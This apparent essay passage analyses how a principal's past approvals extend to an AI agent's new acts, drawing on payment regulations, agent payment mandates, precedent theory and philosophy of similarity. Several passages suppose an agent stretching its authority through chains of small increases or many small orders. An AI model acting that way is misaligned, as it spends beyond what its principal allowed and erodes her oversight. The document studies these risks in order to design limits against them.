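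Here the principal can prefer the small orders without being risk-averse, because their average loss is a hundred times lower. Each approval carried little risk partly because she could refuse the next order if something went wrong. A single order for the whole sum removes that option, and her approval of the small orders doesn't show that she would give it up.

But she has to learn of the loss in time. If ten orders are already on their way when the first one fails to arrive, the expected loss rises from $0.50 to $5. If she doesn't notice until all hundred have gone out, the expected loss is $50, so splitting the order has gained her nothing.

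The argument also assumes that a fraudulent supplier cheats on small orders. A patient supplier would deliver a hundred small orders and wait to cheat on a large one. The manager would learn nothing about fraud from those deliveries, and the expected loss on the $2,500 order would still be $50.

If fraudulent suppliers always cheat on the first order, one delivered parcel proves that the supplier is honest, and a $2,500 order after that carries no risk of fraud. Suppose instead that half of them cheat at once and half wait for a large order. After the small orders go well, the chance that this supplier is a fraud falls from 2% to about 1%, and the expected loss on the large order falls to about $25. A good record is therefore a reason to order more, but a weaker one than the number of deliveries suggests, because a supplier waiting to cheat on a large order would also deliver the small ones.

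### Chains of small increases

An agent that wants to spend $2,500 could reason in small steps. An order for $480 is much like one for $400, so if the manager's approvals cover $400, they surely cover $480. If they cover $480, they cover $576. If a 20% increase always counts as similar, the eleventh step passes $2,500. Lowering the limit to 5% only raises the number of steps to 38.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. The agent's version starts from the claim that $400 is covered and adds the rule that if an amount is covered, so is an amount 20% higher. Together they imply that no amount is too large, so anyone who believes the manager has some limit must reject one of them, and it should be the rule.

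It seems reasonable that many small approvals need not cover a large act, because similarity does not pass along a chain. $400 is similar to $480, and $480 to $576, but it does not follow that $400 is similar to $2,972. Similarly, under the power law with a = 1, a manager whose limit is at least $400 has an 83% chance of having a limit of at least $480. If she does, the chance that her limit is at least $576 is again 83%, and so on. Each step is likely, but the chance that her limit reaches $2,972, eleven steps above $400, is 13%.

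The usual remedy is to measure only from explicit approvals. If the manager approved $400, the agent may go up to $480 without asking, but an order it placed on its own at $480 doesn't become the starting point for the next. The approvals must be explicit because section 43 also lets a principal's silence count as acceptance. If every order the manager didn't question became a new starting point, her limit could gradually rise to $2,500 without her saying anything.

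Measuring from explicit approvals stops the chain, but it does not justify the 20% margin, which the manager never mentioned. The power law would turn the choice of margin into a choice of how much risk of error to accept. At a = 1, an agent that accepts an 83% chance of being within her limit can go to $480, while one that wants 95% has to stop at $421. Somebody still has to pick the percentage. Any cutoff that covers $480 but not $481 is somewhat arbitrary, but this does little harm when the agent can ask about anything beyond it.

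Real approvals can form a chain too. The agent could request $480, then $576, and so on, and get a yes each time. By the eleventh request the manager has approved an order for $2,972. This is not a paradox, because she approved every order. But she may have agreed each time because the price was close to the last one, without noticing how much it had risen overall. If the agent or a supplier gains from higher spending, that is a reason to distrust the sequence. Showing the first order's price beside the latest one in each request would make the drift easier to see.

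### Small acts that add up

The same problem arises in reverse when small permitted acts add up to a large one. Suppose the manager tells the agent that it may place any order of up to $400 without asking. The agent then places seven $400 orders, spending $2,800 in total. Each order is within the limit and may be identical to one she approved herself. The agent need not be dishonest, since it might check each order against the limit as the need comes up.

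The arguments for treating small orders leniently all weaken when the orders come close together. Her record includes approved totals as well as approved prices. If she has never approved more than $900 in a month, seven orders totaling $2,800 in an afternoon are as far outside her record as a single order at that price would be. The power-law formula applies to totals as well as prices. If all seven orders go to one supplier and that supplier collapses, she loses all of them together, so the risk to her finances is the same as with one large order. And in one afternoon she has no time to see how the first order turns out before the others are placed.

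A limit on single amounts needs a limit on totals as well. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 is within the limit, and the next two may be as well, but a fourth could exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Checking the fourth purchase alone would not reveal the problem, so someone has to keep track of the earlier three.

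A limit on total spending also needs a time period. With a limit of $1,000 per calendar month, an agent can spend $1,000 on 31 January and another $1,000 the next day. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous 30 days, prevents this. Spending can still accumulate slowly, since $1,000 a month is $12,000 a year.

### Payment rules that name the amount

Banks have had to decide for years when a customer's approval of one payment covers another. In the European Union, the rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) and concern *strong customer authentication*, in which the bank checks the customer's identity by asking for at least two kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint).

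By default, the check on an online payment produces a code that is valid only for one amount and one payee, so a code for €400 does not cover €401. A customer can approve a batch of payments at once, but the code is then tied to the total and the named payees, so seven payments of €400 need a code for €2,800.

The Regulation then lets banks skip the check in certain cases.

| Case | What has to match | Cap on one payment | Cap on the total |
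|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | The payee is on a list the customer made | None | None |
| Recurring payment (Article 14) | Same payee and same amount | The original amount | None |
| Small online payment (Article 16) | Nothing | €30 | €100, or five payments, since the last check |
| Contactless payment in a shop (Article 11) | Nothing | €50 | €150, or five payments, since the last check |

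The trusted-payee exemption has no cap, but it doesn't contradict the case for treating amount separately, because the customer has to put the payee on the list herself and the bank has to carry out the full check when she does. A hundred payments to the same plumber would not put him on the list. Recurring payments work similarly. The customer confirms the series once and the later payments go through unchecked, but the bank has to check again if she amends the series. A subscription therefore cannot rise by 20% a year under the original confirmation.

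Small payments don't have to match anything, so only the caps limit them. One cap applies to each payment and the other to a run of payments. A successful identity check resets the running total to zero. Together, the caps limit how much a thief with a stolen card can take before someone has to prove who they are.

The €100 limit applies to *previous* payments, so on a literal reading a customer who has already spent €100 unchecked can still make one more payment of €30. On the same reading, a bank that counts payments instead could let through six payments of €30, for a total of €180. The total also depends on whose payments are added together. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to each person who may use it, and whether card payments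 and bank transfers count together. If two people share an account and each has separate counts for cards and transfers, their €100 limits add up to €400.

The figures are policy choices, and regulators elsewhere have chosen slightly different ones. In Britain, the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, as it stood in April 2025, set limits of £25 for one payment and £85 for the total, with the same count of five. Regulators chose €30 to keep the cost of mistakes low, not because anyone had found that customers become unwilling at that amount. They didn't have to claim that a €29 payment resembles earlier ones more than a €31 payment does.

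Another exemption does rely on the customer's history. Article 18 lets a bank skip the check if its analysis, which must consider her previous spending patterns, finds a low risk of fraud. But the amount must also stay below a threshold in the Regulation's annex, so a large enough payment still needs the check, however normal it looks for her.

These exemptions determine only whether the bank must verify who is paying. A thief may be able to spend €25 without verification, but he still has no permission from the cardholder. The caps are better evidence of how much risk a careful institution will accept without asking than of what a customer has agreed to.

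The EU is replacing the law behind these rules, but the 2018 limits still apply. The Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt the text (The Legal 500, *EU PSD3/PSR*, 2026). Parliament's vote is provisionally set for 14 December 2026 (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). Most of the new provisions apply 21 months after the law enters into force, which means late 2028 at the earliest.

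American law requires that customers be warned when the amount of a recurring payment changes. Wolters Kluwer's *Preauthorized Transfers to a Consumer's Account (Direct Deposits)* explains that Regulation E covers *preauthorized transfers*, which a consumer approves in advance and which then happen at regular intervals without further action from her. Under *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the consumer has to sign an authorisation. If a payment will differ from the previous one or from the amount she authorised, the payee or her bank must send her written notice at least ten days beforehand. She can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due, so the notice leaves her about a week to object.

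Silence therefore has more effect than it does under the European rule for recurring payments. If the electricity company plans to take $180 instead of $120, it gives notice, and the payment goes ahead unless she acts. Her original signature covers a type of payment, and the notice lets her reject a particular one. That is sensible for a utility bill, since nobody can fix the amount in advance, but it depends on her receiving and reading the notice. Under the official commentary from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, a bank does not break the rules if the payee fails to send the notice.

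The regulation also lets the consumer agree to fewer notices in either of two ways. She can choose to get a notice only when a payment falls outside a set range, which must be one she could anticipate, such as from a household's lowest summer gas bill to its highest winter one. Or she can choose to get a notice only when a payment differs from the *most recent* one by more than an agreed amount.

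The second option allows the chain of increases that explicit approvals are meant to prevent. Suppose she agrees to a difference of $80 and the latest payment was $400. The next payment can be $480, the one after that $560, and the 27th increase takes the payment past $2,500 without any advance notice. With monthly payments, this would take more than two years, and she could see every payment on her bank statements. But the fixed range and the ordinary rule both protect her better. The ends of the range stay where she agreed to put them, and the ordinary rule also compares each payment with the amount she authorised.

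### Price caps for AI agents

Because software agents now shop for people, payment companies have written similar limits into *mandates*, which are signed records of what an agent may spend. One of the most detailed public designs is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google began. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, she approves the exact purchase after seeing the finished basket. If she is absent, she signs an *open* mandate beforehand that sets limits on the purchase. The agent later signs a *closed* mandate for a particular purchase, and the companies that handle the payment check it against her limits.

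AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set: a price range for a single payment, permitted payees, payment dates, a rule on repeat use and a total budget. In the worked example, the user allows one merchant and up to $200. The agent spends $199, and the open mandate expires an hour after it was created.

With a price cap of this kind, the agent doesn't need to infer T from past purchases, because the user has stated a limit. A user who allows up to $200 for headphones has permitted $199, but she would presumably still prefer the same pair for $120. The range can also have a minimum, which is useful because a very low price can be a warning. If she expected to pay about $150 and a shop offers the headphones for $12, they may be fake.

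A cap on one payment limits the total only if the agent can't reuse the mandate. To prevent reuse, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, so the payment companies need to keep their own count of purchases made with each mandate.

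When an agent may reuse a mandate, the new payment plus all earlier ones must not exceed the budget. But if a user allows repeat purchases "on demand" at up to $100 each and sets neither a budget nor a maximum number of purchases, the mandate has no limit on the total. Units are another risk, because a program that mixed up dollars and cents would be wrong by a factor of 100. AP2's documentation defines the single-payment cap in cents, and its worked example uses 20000 for $200, but a shorter example in the same document has a maximum of 100.50.

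Other companies have had to work out what resets a total. The payments company Dakota once required customers to cancel a mandate and create a new one if they wanted to change its limit. The software counted spending per mandate, so the agent silently got a new budget each time, and an agent or a customer could have doubled the spending without breaking any limit. Dakota now keeps the running total when the limit changes. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

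Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers a cap on each payment an agent makes and a rolling cap on the total. Each total has to be in a single currency because the software cannot add up amounts in different ones. A single-payment cap set for one currency also does not limit payments in any other. Each limit works as described, but a customer who thought she had capped all the agent's payments may have capped only some of them.

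Card companies are converging on the same few limits. Mastercard has published a specification called Verifiable Intent. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists the specification's payment constraints as allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express released a framework in October 2026 that records the merchant and a maximum budget, which the customer approves before the AI agent buys anything. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft in September that would let the companies in a payment share a record of the customer's limits, including running totals.

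Most of this is very new. When American Express launched its framework, no outside system was using it, and EMVCo's draft was a non-binding consultation. As of 28 July 2026, Lumar, a company that analyses websites, rated AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by outside companies. Mastercard has gone a little further. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a live purchase of a cup of coffee under Verifiable Intent. Such a small purchase does little to test what happens near a spending limit. The article also reports a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business.

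Price is prominent in these designs partly because software can check it. American Express says it intends to cover charges caused by an agent's error, but it may reject claims where the customer's instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. Both sides will agree that $199 is under $200, but they may not agree on whether a pair of headphones is "really nice".

Adding up the money spent also misses other effects. *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that ten purchases, each of them permitted, can leave a company dependent on one supplier, spread its sensitive data across several services or tie it into overlapping contracts. An agent could do all of this well within its budget. If it signed the office up for ten free trials that each required the staff list, neither a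 price cap nor a budget would stop it, and ten companies would have the names of everyone who works there.

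## Comparing a new act with approved ones feature by feature

The office manager has not stated a spending cap, so her agent has only the 40 approved orders to go on. Most ways of extending them need a number that she never gave, such as a 20% margin or a weight for each feature. The agent can avoid needing such numbers by going ahead only if some approved order was at least as risky as the new one in every relevant feature. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument, Latin for "from the stronger", because if she accepted the riskier order, she has even more reason to accept the safer one.

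If a manager's approvals extend beyond the orders she approved, the method shows how far. She can still insist on seeing every order, however safe it is.

### An order without weights

To state the comparison exactly, describe each act x by its features x₁ to xₖ. For each feature i, write xᵢ ≤ᵢ yᵢ if the value in x is no riskier than the value in y. Then

x ≤ y if and only if xᵢ ≤ᵢ yᵢ for every i from 1 to k,

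and an approved act a covers a new act x if x ≤ a. Mathematicians call a relation like ≤ a *partial order*. Every act is no riskier than itself. If x is no riskier than y, and y is no riskier than z, then x is no riskier than z. Two acts that are each no riskier than the other have the same description. The order is "partial" because there can be pairs for which neither x ≤ y nor y ≤ x holds. Such pairs are *incomparable*.

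In the purchasing example, a smaller amount is less risky than a larger one, and refundable terms are less risky than non-refundable ones. Nobody has said whether supplier A or supplier B is riskier, so for now an approved order from one does not cover any order from the other.

| New order | Approved order that was at least as risky in every feature | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| $300, refundable, from A | $400, refundable, from A | Yes |
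| $80, non-refundable, from A | $90, non-refundable, from A | Yes |
| $300, refundable, from B | None; the largest from B was $50 | No |
| $300, non-refundable, from A | None; the largest non-refundable order was $90 | No |
| $5, non-refundable, from B | None; every order from B was refundable | No |

The manager has accepted every feature of the uncovered orders in some past order. She has bought from B, spent more than $300 and agreed to non-refundable terms. A program that stored the riskiest value she has accepted for each feature would treat $400 non-refundable orders from B as approved. But she may have spent $400 because she could return the goods, and given up the refund because only $90 was at stake. The feature-by-feature comparison avoids this mistake because it requires a single approved order to be at least as risky as the new one in every feature.

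The comparison also can't drift upwards as the 20% margin did, because after any number of "no riskier than" steps, the new act is still no riskier than the order the chain started from.

The number of approvals makes no difference. In the log, only the largest order in each of the three groups affects the result, and the other 37 approvals add nothing. One careless approval at $400 therefore extends the scope as far as thirty careful ones would, which fits badly with the American rule that a principal must accept a series of acts. An agent could guard against slips by requiring, for example, three approved orders that were each at least as risky as the new one. Somebody would then again have to choose a number, though it would matter less than a weight or a margin.

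### Why so many acts are incomparable

Two acts are comparable only if one is riskier in every feature where they differ, which becomes unlikely when there are many features. Suppose that acts differ in all k features, that each feature runs from safe to risky, and that an act's risk in one feature is independent of its risk in the others. The probability that a given act is riskier than another in every feature is then (1/2)ᵏ, or one in eight for three features and one in 32 for five.

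A long record of approvals helps less as the number of features grows. If 40 approved acts and a new act all come at random from the same source, and the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 covers the new act is 98% with one feature, 75% with three and 41% with five. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because real features are seldom independent and an agent's requests are not random.

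Incomparable acts often involve a trade-off. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) gives an example from trade secret disputes, where a court has to decide whether using the secret gave a firm a competitive advantage. In one precedent the firm saved 8 months and $500,000, and in another it saved 24 months but only $100,000. Both courts found an advantage. In a new case the firm saved 20 months and $300,000, less money than in the first precedent and less time than in the second, so neither precedent settles it.

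The proposed solution is to draw a straight line through the two precedents, which means adopting a weighted score. The line treats $100,000 as worth four months, so both precedents score 28 (8 + 20 and 24 + 4), and the new case scores 32. A case with 14 months and $300,000 scores 26 and falls short. But the precedents alone don't determine where the line goes, because a line at 26 would fit them equally well and would admit that case too.

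### The same comparison in the theory of precedent

Judges in common-law countries have to decide new cases consistently with earlier ones, so legal theorists have spent decades studying how far a past decision extends. One of their answers is the a fortiori comparison. According to the philosopher John Horty's *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes* (2019), Larry Alexander named it the *result model* in 1989. Horty later formalized it.

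Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, explains this kind of comparison with a judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail. Strong community ties and a record of appearing for trial favour release, while a risk of reoffending counts against it. Suppose the judge released someone with strong ties and no risk of reoffending who had failed to appear in the past. The judge should then also release a second defendant who is the same except that he has always appeared.

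Let X be the set of facts that favoured a past decision and Y the set of facts against it. A new case with favourable facts X′ and opposing facts Y′ must have the same outcome if X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y, that is, if the new case has every fact that favoured the old decision and no new fact against it.

This version improves on comparing risks alone, because the manager also weighed what she would get. If she approved $90 of non-refundable toner because the printers had stopped, an $80 non-refundable order for party balloons would be no riskier, but her reason for buying the toner wouldn't apply to it. The purchase log doesn't record what each order was for, so the two "yes" rows in the table are correct only if the goods were about equally useful.

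Another difference is that a precedent binds later judges, whereas the manager can refuse tomorrow what she accepted today. So for approvals, the result model can at most show what the agent may do until she decides otherwise.

### When the reasons count as well

Judges usually give reasons for their decisions. Under Horty's *reason model*, a past decision also establishes that those reasons outweigh the opposing ones, and later judges must not reverse that ranking. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates this with an airline that refused to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile. The crocodile was in a cage or on a leash, which favoured the passenger, but it was a safety or hygiene risk. The court ruled for the airline because of the risk, and so ranked the risk above the restraint.

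The next passenger has a restrained dog that also poses a risk, but it is her assistance animal. Under the result model, the court may rule for her because she has a favourable fact that the crocodile's owner lacked. Under the reason model, it may also rule for her, but it must rely on the fact that the dog is an assistance animal. If it ruled for her merely because the dog was on a leash, it would rank restraint above risk and contradict the earlier decision.

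In Mullins's example, the two models allow the same outcomes, but they differ once a fact is added. Suppose the crocodile's owner had also failed to give the airline notice, but the court mentioned only the risk. A third passenger then arrives with a caged snake that poses a risk, and he has given notice.

- Under the result model, the court may rule either way, because the airline's case is weaker than before. It can no longer complain about notice.
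- Under the reason model, the court has to rule for the airline. The passenger's only argument is the cage, and the earlier court ranked the risk above it without relying on the missing notice.

A stated reason can therefore apply to more new cases than the result alone. The two models coincide if the court cites every fact in favour of its decision, because the precedent then applies only to new cases that contain all those facts.

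That result explains how to treat an approval given without reasons. When the manager clicks "approve", she doesn't indicate which favourable facts she could have done without, so the agent has to treat all of them as necessary and can use only the result model.

Suppose she approves a non-refundable toner order from A with the comment "yes, we've run out". Two facts favoured the order, the empty printers and a supplier she trusts, but she mentioned only the printers. The following month the office runs out again, and only B has toner, at the same price and also non-refundable. If she had just clicked "approve", her approval would not cover B. With the comment, it does under the reason model, because she ranked the need for toner above the loss of the refund.

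The conclusion depends on how one describes B. If ordering from B merely lacks an advantage that A had, the reason model extends her approval to the new order. If "a supplier she doesn't know well" is itself an objection, there is a new fact against the order, and she could refuse without contradicting herself. Under the result model the description doesn't matter, because the new order is weaker than the approved one either way. Someone who uses stated reasons therefore has to be more careful about what counts as an objection.

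A manager's comments may also deserve less weight than a judge's reasons. A judge writes an opinion knowing that later courts will rely on it, but the manager who typed "yes, we've run out" may have meant only to explain why she was approving toner so late in the quarter. If the agent wrote "we've run out" in its request and she clicked "approve", the reason is even weaker evidence, because it may not be what persuaded her. A comment phrased as a rule, such as "toner is always fine when we've run out", is much safer to rely on.

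Even judges' stated reasons may not bind later courts. Mullins discusses courts that avoid a precedent by treating a fact the earlier court never relied on as necessary to its decision. For example, a later court could say that the crocodile's owner lost partly because he gave no notice. Mullins shows that if courts may always do this, the reason model collapses into the result model, because they can narrow any stated reason until it includes every fact that favoured the winning side. He defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling and by proposing further constraints on when courts may do it.

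The manager can narrow her own words, but the agent has no similar freedom to reinterpret her reasons so that they cover more. If she says in June that she only ever meant toner from A, she settles what the agent may do from then on. But on the evidence account of consent, an order the agent placed with B in May, relying on what she had written, could still have been within her permission.

### Stated limits on an amount

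The reasons so far have been facts that are either present or absent, but some features, such as amounts, come in degrees. Horty extended both models to these features, which he calls *dimensions*, and found that the difference between the models disappeared.

A spending limit shows why. Suppose the manager approves a $90 order and adds "fine, it's under $200". The agent then proposes a $150 order with the same supplier and terms. Most people would say she has already permitted it. But in Horty's first version of the reason model for dimensions, she could refuse it without contradicting herself, by objecting that it costs over $100. By approving the $90 order, she ranked "under $200" above every objection that was true of that order, and "over $100" was not true of it. Any price above $90 allows a new objection of this kind, so her approval stops at $90, just as it would have without the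 comment.

That is an odd result for permission, since the point of mentioning $200 was presumably to allow more than $90. Horty offers two refinements, and either one makes the models differ again.

One constraint applies when an earlier rule covers the new case but supports the opposite outcome. The new decision then cannot be based on a dimension that the rule already dealt with. If a manager has said that orders under $200 are fine, she cannot reject a $150 order because of its price, though she can object to its terms.

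The other refinement allows only certain thresholds as reasons, such as figures that already have some significance. If the office recognises only $200 and $500 as limits, no threshold lies between $90 and $150, so she has no consistent ground for refusing. Recognising $100 as well would give her one. When Horty translates yes-or-no facts into dimensions, each refinement reproduces the results of the original reason model.

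An approver's comment may not tell the agent what to do about features it leaves out. Suppose she wrote "fine, it's under $200" about a $90 order from supplier A, and the agent is now considering a $150 order from supplier B. On a broad reading, only the price matters, so the comment covers the new order. On a narrow reading, she raised the price limit from $90 to $200, but the supplier and terms still have to be no riskier than before. The narrow reading suits an agent better, because she had no reason to think about B when she wrote the comment, and the agent can ask her if it wants the broad reading.

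### The direction of risk depends on the purpose

The comparison needs no weights, but it does require specifying which direction is riskier for each feature. A lower amount is usually safer for a purchase and riskier for a sale. If the manager lets the agent sell an old printer for $400, she has permitted a sale at $450 on the same terms but not one at $40. A program that stored this approval as "transactions up to $400" would wrongly sell the printer for $40 and turn down $450.

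Distinguishing buying from selling does not fully solve the problem. If the agent sells ten printers for $400 in total, the amount matches the approved sale, but each printer sells for only $40. The comparison has to use the price per printer and treat selling more printers as riskier, since she may want to keep some.

For some features, an approval does not safely extend in either direction. A manager who approves heating the office to 20°C has not permitted 12°C or 28°C. Ranking temperatures by their distance from 20°C assumes that 20°C was her ideal and not merely a temperature she could tolerate.

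A smaller act can also be worse than a larger one. Suppose she approves sending the details of a contract to three firms that want to bid for it. Sending the same details to only one of them reaches fewer people, so it looks safer on every feature a privacy check would use. But it gives that firm an unfair advantage. The agent can recognize this risk only if it knows that the purpose was a fair competition.

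These exceptions are easier to handle than weights. A clerk who doesn't know how many dollars a refund is worth can still tell that it makes a purchase safer. For most features, the direction is obvious once the type of act and its purpose are clear. If the direction is unclear, it is more cautious to leave the values unordered, so that only an identical value counts as a match.

### Choosing the features and their order

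Adding a feature to the comparison can only reduce the set of covered acts, because a new act must match an approved one on every feature. With no features at all, one approval would cover everything. If the date were a feature and had to match exactly, no approval would cover an act on a later day. The comparison is exact once someone has chosen the features, but choosing them raises the same difficulty as choosing how broadly to describe an approved act.

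How a feature's values are ranked matters just as much. In the table, suppliers A and B were unranked, so no approved order covered the $300 refundable order from B. Suppose the manager considers B more reliable. Every approved order from A then covers the same order from B, and her $400 refundable order from A covers the $300 one from B. If she considers A more reliable, the approved orders from B cover refundable orders from A up to $50, which her larger orders from A already covered. The log is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which view she holds.

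Lawyers in trade-secret cases can use lists of relevant facts that judges and scholars have built up, such as how widely outsiders know the information and how much the owner spent on developing it. Van Woerkom describes how computer programs have used such lists since the 1980s to find precedents for each side. An office has no such list. The agent could ask the manager which features matter, or borrow a list from similar offices, but then it would again have to judge similarity, this time between offices.

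Van Woerkom also discusses three ways in which the simplest result model misrepresents cases, each with a counterpart in approvals. One is that many features come in degrees, which Horty's dimensions can represent. Another is that some features are conclusions from other features. In the bail example, a judge might infer the risk of reoffending from a criminal record and level of education. "Reliable supplier" is a similar conclusion, perhaps drawn from past deliveries and how quickly the supplier paid refunds. If the agent compares suppliers on those facts, two reliable suppliers may be incomparable because one delivers faster and the other refunds faster. If it compares them on reliability, they may match, but then somebody has to decide what makes a supplier reliable.

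Finally, a feature may be missing from the record. Van Woerkom points out that a missing fact may be unknown or may not matter, as when a judge refuses bail for other reasons and never assesses the risk of reoffending. If the agent treats the purpose missing from the purchase log as irrelevant, it can order balloons based on the past paper orders. If it assumes the purpose may differ, no past order covers a new one. The best remedy is to record the purpose from now on, though the first 40 approvals will still lack it.

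### Refusals and contradictions

An agent that considers only past approvals will ignore refusals. Suppose the manager refuses a $300 refundable order from A because the budget is tight. Her earlier approval was for $400, so the agent would place the $300 order anyway.

Refusals work in the opposite direction. If she refused an act r, the agent should not do any act x with r ≤ x, because x is at least as risky. Suppose she refuses a $100 refundable order from B. That rules out every order from B for $100 or more, including the $2,500 non-refundable one. Her approvals still cover refundable orders from B up to $50. Her past decisions don't settle whether the agent may place refundable orders from B between $50 and $100, or non-refundable ones under $100.

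A refusal without a reason is as hard to interpret as an approval without one. If she refused the $100 order because the office already had enough chairs, her refusal shows nothing about how much she would spend on paper from B. But extending a refusal too far leads to an unnecessary question, while extending an approval too far may cost money, so the agent can interpret refusals broadly.

Approvals and refusals can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example in which the plaintiff won one case and the defendant won another, although the facts of the second favoured the plaintiff more strongly. If the facts of a third case fall between the two, the first precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and the second a ruling for the defendant, and the facts alone do not settle which precedent should prevail.

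The manager could produce the same situation with a single click, by refusing a $70 refundable order from A. Every refundable order from A between $70 and $400 would then be both covered by her approvals and ruled out by her refusal, as would non-refundable ones between $70 and $90. Under the result model, the conflict affects only orders in those ranges, so the agent can still rely on her approvals for a $60 refundable order from A. The usual definitions of the reason model assume a consistent record. Applied literally to an inconsistent one, they would require both outcomes in every new case, because no further decision could remove the contradiction.

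A contradiction has several possible explanations that call for different responses. She may have changed her mind, as the lenders in the Murray mortgage case apparently did, in which case the later decision should prevail. One of her answers may have been a mistake. Or the list of features may be incomplete. If she refused the $70 order because the same paper had arrived the day before, adding the feature "already in stock" removes the contradiction, and her earlier approvals still cover orders for things the office lacks. An agent that always followed the latest decision would stop buying paper even when the office had none.

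### Uses in software

Some researchers want to use these models outside the courts. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, aims to generalize the reason model so that AI systems can represent norms they acquire automatically, in a form that people can check and understand. Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, examines the strengths and weaknesses of Horty's reason model with dimensions for automated decisions. He notes that machine learning suits many tasks but often hides how it reaches its decisions, whereas decisions made with formal logic are easier to follow. Van Woerkom grants that critics have questioned the result model as an account of common-law precedent, but thinks it is still useful for modeling a fortiori reasoning, particularly in AI.

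The comparison would be simple to run for software permissions. A coding agent's permission checker could record whether each act reads, edits or deletes a file, how sensitive the file is, who can see the result, and whether the file is on a practice copy or the live website. If a programmer approved editing an ordinary file on the live site, the checker would let the agent read that file, or edit the same file on a practice copy, as long as no more people could see the result. It would stop the agent from reading a file of passwords because that file is more sensitive, even though reading is a milder action than editing. Most of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey would stop the agent there too.

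A text pattern such as `Bash(python:*)` cannot support this comparison, because it doesn't indicate which commands are riskier. The checker would have to find out what each command would do, including where a nickname like "origin" currently points. If the checker used a language model to fill in the features, and the labels varied from run to run as some did in Yan's test, it could allow an act once and block the same act later.

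## Whether similarity between acts can be measured

The feature-by-feature comparison gives no answer when a new order is safer than the approved ones in one respect and riskier in another. A similarity score would avoid this problem by reducing each pair of orders to a single number, so that a familiar supplier could make up for a higher price. The agent could then place any order whose similarity to an approved one is above some cutoff. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether such a number measures anything.

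### Counting what two acts share

The obvious way to build a score is to count the descriptions that fit both acts. Consider four orders, two approved and two new:

- W, approved: $400, refundable, from A
- X, new: $380, refundable, from A
- Y, approved: $90, non-refundable, from A
- Z, new: $2,500, non-refundable, from B

X looks far more like W than Z does. Each description applies to some group of these four orders, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible groups, including the empty one. The table lists every group that contains W and at least one of X and Z.

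| Group | A description that picks it out | Fits W and X | Fits W and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | Refundable | Yes | No |
| W, X, Y | From A | Yes | No |
| W, X, Z | Costs more than $100 | Yes | Yes |
| W, Z | Costs $400 or more | No | Yes |
| W, Y, Z | Costs under $100, or $400 or more | No | Yes |
| W, X, Y, Z | Is an order | Yes | Yes |

W shares four descriptions with X and four with Z. Every other pair also shares four, because a group that contains two given orders can include or leave out each of the other two, so there are 2 × 2 such groups. Among n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ groups.

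The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used this count to attack the idea of overall similarity. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", he leaves out the empty group, which doesn't affect the result. Satosi Watanabe proved a version for descriptions in 1969 and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, as Blumson recounts in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, since the theorem seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

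*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) later proved a more general theorem that also covers Goodman's "grue", an invented word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so we can't tell from those emeralds which word will fit the next one. Similarly, every order the manager has approved is both "an order" and "an order for $400 or less".

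One possible reply is that "costs under $100, or $400 or more" is an artificial description that shouldn't count, and Blumson considers several ways to make this precise. The problem already arises with sixteen descriptions, although some writers blame the infinite number of possible ones. Other writers count only some descriptions as real properties, but Blumson argues that many of these theories don't avoid the problem. On the philosopher David Armstrong's theory, for example, he thinks each thing ends up with at most one property, so any two different things resemble each other to degree zero. Blumson's own solution is to weight each shared property by how natural or important it is.

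Weighting the descriptions breaks the tie. If "refundable", "from A" and "costs more than $100" count for one point each and the other descriptions for nothing, W and X score 3 while W and Z score 1. But an auditor who reviews only orders of $400 or more would group W with Z and separate them from X. Goodman expected this reply and thought importance too changeable to settle anything. He points out that at an airport, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the luggage, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about where it is going.

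His example of three glasses is closer to the problem of permission. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. Someone who had agreed to drink the first would have a serious complaint if a waiter brought the second because it looked the same.

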